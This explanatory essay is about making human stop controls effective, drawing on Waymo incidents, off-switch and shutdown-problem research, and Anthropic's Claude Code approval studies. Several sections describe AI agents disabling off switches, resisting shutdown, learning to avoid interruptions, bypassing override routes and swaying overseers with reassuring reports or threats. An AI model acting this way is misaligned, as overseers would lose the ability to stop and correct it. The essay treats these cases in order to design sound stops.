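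On a freeway there may be no time for any of this. On 6 November 2026 a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. That is a way of intervening, of a sort, but it puts the officer in danger. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a state law that has required companies since July 2026 to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds. At 65 miles an hour a car covers nearly 900 metres in that time, so a telephone would have been little use.

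### When requests outnumber staff

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened the traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to a filing by Waymo (2026), the first lights failed around noon without causing the cars much trouble, but at about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

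Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company says that ordinary congestion caused some of them and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled car blocked an ambulance on its way to an emergency. Staff rang the hotline at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the Saturday before. It acknowledges that it can't neatly separate the problems the cars caused from those the power cut would have caused anyway.

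Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension prevented new rides but didn't move cars that were already stuck, and a car stopped in a junction is unsafe.

Simple arithmetic shows how such a backlog arises. If 200 cars ask for help at once, and 20 staff each need one minute per request, the staff can answer 20 cars a minute. The last cars get their answer after ten minutes:

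200 requests × 1 minute ÷ 20 staff = 10 minutes

The company would need 100 staff to answer every request within two minutes. On an ordinary day, with perhaps ten requests a minute, most of the staff would have nothing to do. Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because a power cut or an earthquake makes the cars need help at the same time.

The queue grows without limit if requests keep arriving faster than staff can answer them. With 25 new requests a minute and the same 20 staff, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes.

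Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. During the power cut, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. If they had all requested help at once, and all 70 staff had spent one minute on each request, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. But a car that gets through one dark junction may need help again at the next, so demand could have been much higher. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some stuck robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first.

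The order of the queue matters just as much for emergency crews. An ambulance driver whose request joins the back of the 200 waits ten minutes, instead of the minute at most that it would take for somebody to become free if the request went to the front. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its emergency hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Reserving a few staff for that line would add very little to the other cars' wait.

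Reducing the number of requests for help usually works better than hiring more staff to answer them. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, and its product manager says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars told about an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. One person can redirect the whole fleet this way. If this removed nine requests in ten, the 20 staff in the example would clear the rest in a minute. However, a wrong instruction would also reach every car at once.

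An instruction written in advance also works only for the problem it describes. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED (2026) reported. The lights had not failed this time. A company can't write an instruction for every event that might confuse its cars, so it still needs spare staff and a way to clear the road without them.

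### When people cannot act in time

Let *r* be the harm a fault does each minute, *T* the total time people realistically need to halt it, and *L* the greatest harm the organisation is willing to accept. For harm that grows steadily, the system is acceptable only if

*r* × *T* ≤ *L*

To limit Knight's loss to $5 million, its staff would have needed to halt SMARS in about 30 seconds. Better alarms and a rehearsed procedure might reduce *T* from 45 minutes to five, but are unlikely to reduce it to 30 seconds. When people can't get *T* low enough, the designer has to change something other than how people respond.

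Often the best change is to let the system halt automatically and have a person review the halt afterwards. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked this way. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that the company's driverless lorries make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote assistant responds. A slow response then delays the journey instead of endangering lives. But the system must be able to reach a safe state by itself. The cars in San Francisco also stopped automatically, but some stopped in the middle of junctions.

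False alarms limit this approach. If the benefits office's software normally suspends about 20 claims a night, a rule that halts it at 25 will stop it needlessly every few days, and staff will soon want to remove the rule. A limit of 100 would rarely cause a false alarm and would still have caught the mistyped threshold that led to 900 suspensions.

Slower operation reduces *r*. An agent that updates one claim a minute instead of four does a quarter of the damage before the clerk reacts, though the 600 claims then take ten hours instead of two and a half. It makes sense to run the agent slowly at first and speed it up once somebody has checked the early results. Tighter limits on what a system can do, such as a cap on the benefits office's nightly suspensions, bound the total harm however long people take to react. The revised MCAS, for example, can't move the stabiliser further than the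 pilots can counter.

If none of these is enough, the organisation should not use the system in that setting. California reached this conclusion about Waymo's driverless cars on freeways. On 5 November 2026, the day before the incident with the highway patrol, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from all state freeways because of the danger to road workers, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, but it also paused freeway rides in other states.

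Waymo's overall safety record is good, and the company says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But that average doesn't help a road worker who has no way of stopping a particular car. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the cars drove into the closure in November even though similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. The cars can still operate on city streets, where lower speeds give everyone more time to react. Waymo is also still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake without phoning anybody if they are still paying attention after hours of watching the car drive itself.

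## Keeping the stop effective when the system has a reason to avoid it

Knight's trading program did not hinder the people trying to halt it, but an AI agent that plans its own steps towards a goal might, because a halt would usually prevent it from reaching that goal.

Suppose a robot has the goal of fetching coffee and rates each plan by its chance of success. There is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it always succeeds. The ordinary plan scores 0.9 and a plan that begins by disabling the switch scores 1, so the robot disables the switch. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), gives the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper stresses that the robot needs no built-in instinct for survival to act this way.

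The argument doesn't show that an agent will always disable its off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Disabling the switch would then help it get the coffee but conflict with that other goal, and its choice would depend on how it weighs the two. But developers can't directly observe which goals an agent has learned in training, and some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

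### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much she would value a particular action. It moves first. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

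Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to her and 0.4 that it is worth −20. She knows which it is. The average values are:

- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switch off: 0
- defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would hurt her. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative, here 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

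If the person overseeing the robot wrongly blocks 30% of good actions and wrongly allows 30% of bad ones, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8, which still beats the alternatives. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, deferring to her yields 7 and acting yields 10, so the robot has no incentive to defer.

| Robot's belief that the action is worth +10 and not −20 | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
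|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 30% | 7 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100% | 30% | 10 | 0 | 7 |

If the human errs 30% of the time, the robot does best to defer to her only when its confidence is between about 46% and 82%. It does better to switch itself off when its confidence is below that range, and to ignore her when it is above.

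A system is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation can lead a system to ignore a competent operator whose judgement it underrates. If the system is certain that an action is worth +10 when its true value is −20, it will override the operator who could have prevented the loss.

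The human's choice also has to carry information. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is worse than switching off. Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as unsure as possible, because it then does less useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

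### What the game leaves out

In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what she wants, and then decide. In the example, deferring to a person who errs 30% of the time is worth 1.8. If the robot could learn the answer elsewhere and err 10% of the time, disabling the switch and then acting on what it learned would be worth 4.6.

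Later work has examined the other assumptions. Some of the original results assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that the human's mistakes follow a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice without them. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a related kind of system shuts down when it should if, among other conditions, the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the system has access to what she has observed. The second condition fails if, for example, a clerk has just taken a phone call from a claimant and the system has no access to what was said.

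The most serious criticism concerns programming errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The system is supposed to learn what she wants from her instructions. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54.

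The faulty system is still uncertain about what she wants, as it should be under the theory, but it ignores her order to stop because, whatever she wants, it now rates the risky action above both the safe one and shutting down. The fault coincides with the −50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Nothing in the game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative however well she plays.

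In Carey's next version, the only change is that a shutdown order always overrides the system's own choice. The human can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the system does something else. The human gets 1 when the system works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can take a route that bypasses the point where the override works, the average is negative again.

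Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't fix this. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working well, and nobody benefits from it. A more careful version gives the system exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, so that it has no preference between the two. Small differences in reward then determine whether people can stop it. The system lets people stop it if avoiding the switch would reduce its reward slightly more than passing it would, but avoids the switch if it could gain slightly by using the switch's computing hardware for something else.

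A system's uncertainty therefore protects people only against mistakes in assumptions that its designers had it treat as uncertain. People need a stop most when the designers have overlooked something, and Carey's example represents that situation reasonably well.

### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

The off-switch game covers a single decision. An agent that keeps learning while it works raises another difficulty, because it also learns from each interruption. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside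 now earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

A learning agent in the benefits office could go wrong in the same way. If clerks often interrupted it while it handled claims from self-employed people, it might learn to leave those claims until last, and so avoid oversight without planning to.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if this bias fades with time, so that it ends up choosing as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has the property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that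 makes later rewards count for less:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest Q(*s*′, *a*′) of any available action *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Stepping outside brings the warehouse robot no immediate reward, so the value of the step depends on what follows. Q-learning bases that value on the best action available outside, which is carrying a box, and arrives at about 1. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took. On half the trips somebody shut the robot down and it stood still, so Sarsa values the step at about 0.5 and the robot stays inside. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by having it learn, after an interruption, from an action that the robot's own rule would have chosen instead of the one people forced on it. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can introduce its own bias.

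The proof requires that the button sometimes fail to work at first, because if people always interrupted the robot in the same situation, it could never learn what happens there. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press could fail one time in ten after the robot has been in a situation 100 times, and one time in 100 after 10,000 times. A designer can choose a smaller failure rate, but not zero. That might be acceptable in a simulation, but the stop on a real machine has to work from the first day, even if the robot learns less well as a result.

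Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward correctly describes the task, so their result doesn't cover Carey's misplaced sign. They leave open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without such a table of estimates, can easily gain the property. Developers use methods of that kind to train many of today's language-model agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers systems with several agents, where interrupting one may change what they all learn.

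### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this combination is hard to achieve. In these theorems, an agent's preferring one outcome to another means only that it acts as though it wanted that outcome more.

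The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would follow when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what would follow a press. The theorem assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead, ranks its options consistently and favours better chances of a better outcome, all of which sound harmless. The assumption most open to dispute is that the agent has no preference about tampering with the button in itself.

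An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem shows how rare that is. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in a run, which may be short or long. It prefers more facts to fewer when runs are equally long. Suppose it ranks a short run with three facts and a long run with four as equally good. It prefers a short run with four facts to the short run with three, so it must also prefer it to the long run with four. By the same reasoning, each short run can be ranked equal to at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run. In the other 30 or more, it would gain by influencing how long it runs.

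The third theorem adds that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control the button later. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. This is a problem for designers because an agent with no patience could hardly finish a useful task.

Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Tampering can take many forms, and nobody can predict an AI system's behaviour well enough to be confident that the dislike would be general and strong enough.

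Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something nasty off the pavement but still drop it when its owner tells it to. A request to shut down gives an agent evidence that continuing would be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes would be reluctant to tamper with the button after such a request. This is a good reply to the claim Thorstad is examining, that an AI system on course for a worldwide catastrophe would be hard to switch off. It is less useful to somebody who has to build a stop, because it relies on the agent understanding the request and giving it enough weight, and a fault like Carey's could prevent either.

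Thornley's own remedy drops the second theorem's assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. Someone torn between two careers may stay torn when one of them offers another £10 a year, which shows that the two were not exactly equal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer five facts by noon to four facts by noon, but it would have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at six, so it would have no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other.

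Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train for this with a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to vary the length at random. Thorstad reports that in small grid games where agents collect coins, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores both for collecting coins within a run of a given length and for showing no preference between lengths.

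The drawback is that the agent ignores good reasons to continue. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by moving onto a certain square. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long one 100. An ordinary agent collects 100, while one that picks the length at random averages about 50. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that prolonged its run whenever doing so earned more coins would have the problem the theorems describe. Where people set the length of each task themselves, the loss may not matter much. The larger doubt is whether training an agent to collect coins on a grid would lead to the same behavior when it has an email account and a week's work to do.

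### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A designer might instead give an agent a large bonus for obeying the stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains why no finite bonus is always large enough. Suppose obeying earns 1,000 points and each completed task earns 10. Obeying is worth more if the halt would prevent 50 tasks, but if it would prevent 200, the agent can earn 2,000 points by carrying on. An infinite bonus fails too, because every obedient plan then scores infinity and the agent can't tell good work from bad.

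One proposed solution is for the agent to compare plans first by whether they comply with the instruction to shut down or stay on. It considers how well plans perform the task only when they are equally compliant, so no number of completed tasks can outweigh an instruction to stop. The priority has to depend on the current instruction, because an agent that always valued being off would switch itself off when people needed it.

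Benavoli and colleagues leave the question of how to build such an agent to future work. Learning the priority from examples of people's choices is unreliable. If the examples don't record whether somebody had ordered a shutdown, the agent learns only which outcome people chose more often, and it may then resist shutdown or seek it. The scheme also requires something outside the agent to keep the halt safe, such as a pilot who can take over when an autopilot switches off. The priority applies only to orders that the agent recognises as orders to stop. Absolute priority would not have made Summer Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" work, because the program treated it as conversation.

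### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI does useful work only as a second-best goal, while it can't get itself shut down. It sits inside two barriers, with an off switch between them. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, and the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would also be enough to get through it. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, the designers could set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. An AI that gained such access would go straight to that page.

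Such a valve would work even if nobody had noticed the new ability, which is an advantage over a button that somebody has to press. By design, it violates Thornley's requirement that an agent should not try to cause its own shutdown.

Conitzer lists what would have to be true for the valve to prevent dangerous AI altogether. The designers must foresee every dangerous ability and provide an exit that a weaker AI could already use. Abilities must grow gradually enough that people try out such a weaker AI first. That AI must use the exit at once, without first changing the world to make sure it succeeds. When it does use the exit, people must stop building stronger systems.

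The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier until the AI gets its work done. If that succeeds, people may come to depend on an AI that one day finds a way past the barrier and switches itself off.

### Putting the stop out of the system's reach

Each of these remedies is meant to change what the system will choose. None can be the only protection, because a person reaching for the stop often has reason to think the system's design or training has gone wrong. In Carey's example, the faulty system could leave the human 50 worse off when it was free to ignore an order to stop, but no worse off when the order always overrode its choice. The stop must therefore rest on controls the system cannot alter, such as credentials that somebody else can revoke. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module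 whose code people can verify and that still works when the rest of the program has serious errors.

Designers should aim to give people the same control over stopping a system that they have over MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Thornley explains that MuZero has no information that people could shut it down and no means of preventing them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. An agent with a browser and an email account can do far more, but its designers can still try to keep it from getting information about the stop or a means of preventing it.

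A stop is harder to keep effective against an agent that has a reason to avoid it than against one that is merely faulty. Suppose again that an agent goes wrong in one task out of 100, and that a separate stop fails one time in 50 because it doesn't cover one rarely used route to the payment system. An agent that goes wrong at random takes that route one time in 50, so both failures happen in one task out of 5,000. An agent that looks for a way round the stop may take that route every time, and both failures then happen in one task out of 100. Designers should therefore place the control where all the routes meet. In the benefits office, that is the payment system itself, which can refuse the agent's instructions however they arrive.

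An agent could also prevent a shutdown by influencing the people who would order it. Thornley mentions promises and threats, and a reassuring progress report might be enough. The clerk therefore needs the database's own log when deciding whether to halt the agent, as well as when checking that a halt has worked.

Warning an agent before a halt gives it time to leave its work in good order, which Orseau and Armstrong consider desirable for scheduled interruptions. But an agent with a reason to keep running could use that time to avoid the halt. The office can limit this risk by blocking the agent from starting new work or programs before sending the warning, and by having an outside timer cut off its access, as in a category 1 stop.

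Remedies that influence the agent's choices are still worth adding as they mature, because an agent is less likely to exploit a gap in the controls if it has nothing to gain from doing so. These remedies would matter most for an agent so capable that its designers could no longer tell which controls it could alter. The designers should give such an agent less access until they can tell which controls it can alter.

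## Making sure the person at the control uses it well

Putting a stop out of a system's reach prevents the system from disabling it, but somebody still has to use it. People sometimes fail to use a working control while harm happens in front of them. They also approve dangerous actions without reading them, and they override machines that are right.

### A stop button that nobody pressed

The emergency button at Davis station would have stopped the escalator that trapped Steven McCluskey in February 2026. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about a dozen people walked past him before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. According to Perez, two riders tried to help by pulling at him briefly, then moved on. Pulling does little good when a man's shirt is caught in moving steps, and these riders probably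 didn't know about the button or didn't think of it.

After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and this time somebody used the stop within about two minutes. WHDH (2026) reported that the rider injured her hand and that the person just ahead of her had used the stop. Axios (2026) adds that the injured rider went to hospital.

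We can't tell from two accidents how much the campaign achieved. The second rider had somebody right in front of her, and many passengers must have heard about the first accident on the news. But reminding people takes little effort, and it is easier to look for a button before an emergency than during one. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells riders at a nearby station to note where the buttons are at the top and bottom of the escalator as they approach.

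Perez describes how Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The fear of pranks was reasonable, but the authority had given too little weight to the danger of riders not knowing about the buttons.

### Pilots who land when they should go around

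Trained professionals also leave controls unused, even when they have a clear rule. Airlines set limits on an aircraft's speed, rate of descent and alignment as it comes in to land. An approach outside these limits is unstable, and airline policy requires the crew to break off the landing, climb and try again, which is called going around.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and about 12 of those end in a go-around and 388 in a landing.

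Blajev and Curtis (2017) explained this in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, using surveys of pilots and managers around the world. Pilots considered the limits unrealistic and underestimated the danger of landing from an unstable approach. Managers rarely followed up, and many didn't know how often their own pilots complied. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, people in the industry also mention pride and company pressure, and point out that each safe landing from an unstable approach reinforces the habit. The same can happen to a clerk who approves a doubtful suspension and never hears of it again.

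But some of the 388 landings were probably good decisions. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore argue that pilots should go around only when landing would be riskier, and they concede that existing guidance may require a go-around when an approach carries very little risk. Pilots given such a rule learn to judge for themselves when it applies, including when they are tired and behind schedule.

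Their estimate that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents also looks too high. They seem to have multiplied the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% of runway excursions (when an aircraft runs off the runway) that a go-around would have avoided. But not every accident during approach and landing is an excursion. According to the Foundation's article, excursions are about 30% of all accidents, and 83% of that is about 25%. Even so, few other single decisions could prevent that many accidents.

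### Approving commands without reading them

An approval gate pauses the system until someone answers, so nobody has to remember to press a button. However, people may answer out of habit.

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. For a long time, it asked the user by default before running each command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic ran an experiment to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command.

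A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though no dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

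The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If either the testers or the check could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), barely more than the 937 the check caught alone. A person who reviews everything in this way therefore adds very little to a good automated check.

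The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through that many requests may also have been those who clicked quickly and were less careful from the start. Either way, asking people less often would not be enough, because they missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the beginning.

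Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a developer who could lose a month's work might read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know that somebody is evaluating them. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these factors are unlikely to reverse it for typical users, but the 13.6% could be quite different in real work.

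Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

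The check does less well on an agent's real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

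These results change the earlier calculation of when a gate is worth its cost. The owner of an email agent was going to catch eight in ten wrong deletions, so a gate paid for itself if a wrong deletion did more than £6.25 of harm. If the owner catches only 13.6%, and one deletion in 100 is wrong and each review still costs 5p, the harm has to exceed about £37:

£0.05 ÷ (0.01 × 0.136) ≈ £37

At 5%, the rate for long sessions, it has to exceed £100. So a gate on many small actions is seldom worthwhile and may give its owner a false sense of safety.

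People who tire of approval prompts often remove them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work ahead, compared with 3% of single requests. Plans come up less often, are easier to understand than a line of code, and concern something the user has an opinion about. But in many of those cases the user probably only wanted the work done another way. The rejection rate shows that people read plans, but not that they would notice a danger hidden in one.

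### Stepping in while an agent works

A person who doesn't approve each action can still watch and interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users of Claude Code divide their oversight between approving actions and interrupting. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

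Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Newcomers check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and more encouraging than the result of the experiment with the dangerous command, because it means that many people who stop approving actions still pay attention.

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent longer and harder tasks, or because people who dislike supervising an agent give up before their 750th session. Even experienced users let more than 90% of steps go by without intervening, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

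The reasons people interrupt matter more than the number of interruptions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to carry on alone. These are mostly ordinary redirections by people who want a better result. They show that the control works and that people know how to use it, which the riders at Davis station seem not to have known. They are poor evidence that the same people would spot a rare and harmful command.

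Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So an organisation can't judge its oversight by counting how often people step in.

The agent's own pauses also help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. But an agent asks only when it detects uncertainty, so its questions don't protect against errors it is confident about. Waymo's cars have the same weakness when they mistake a closed lane for an open one.

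### When people override a machine

Using a control more often helps only if people use it at the right moments. Several studies have compared the decisions people changed with what would have happened if they had left the machine's answer alone.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. Workers hired using the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired before it was introduced. But managers who made more exceptions, for example by taking a yellow applicant while a green one was available, hired workers who left sooner. If managers had generally known something useful that was missing from the test's ratings, their exceptions should have improved the results.

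Judges in the United States face a similar choice when they decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares the decisions of judges who overrode an algorithm with what the algorithm recommended. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the study uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to account for this. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

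Random overrides do damage because a good system is usually right. Suppose the benefits office's software is correct in 90 cases out of 100, and a clerk reverses 20 of its decisions at random. On average, 18 of those decisions were correct and two were wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 74. If the clerk instead reverses only eight decisions, because of facts that the software doesn't have, and six of those decisions were wrong, the number rises to 94.

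People can do much better when the machine goes wrong in a way they can see. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and software gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the software calculate some scores from incorrect inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Although nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong, they were less likely to follow those scores, even where overriding one required a supervisor's approval. If the software had decided alone, the fault would have affected every family with a wrong score.

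Giving people an override can also make them more willing to use a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to predict students' scores on a standardised test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own judgement or a statistical model that they knew was imperfect. In the first experiment, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast slightly or change some of them. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model.

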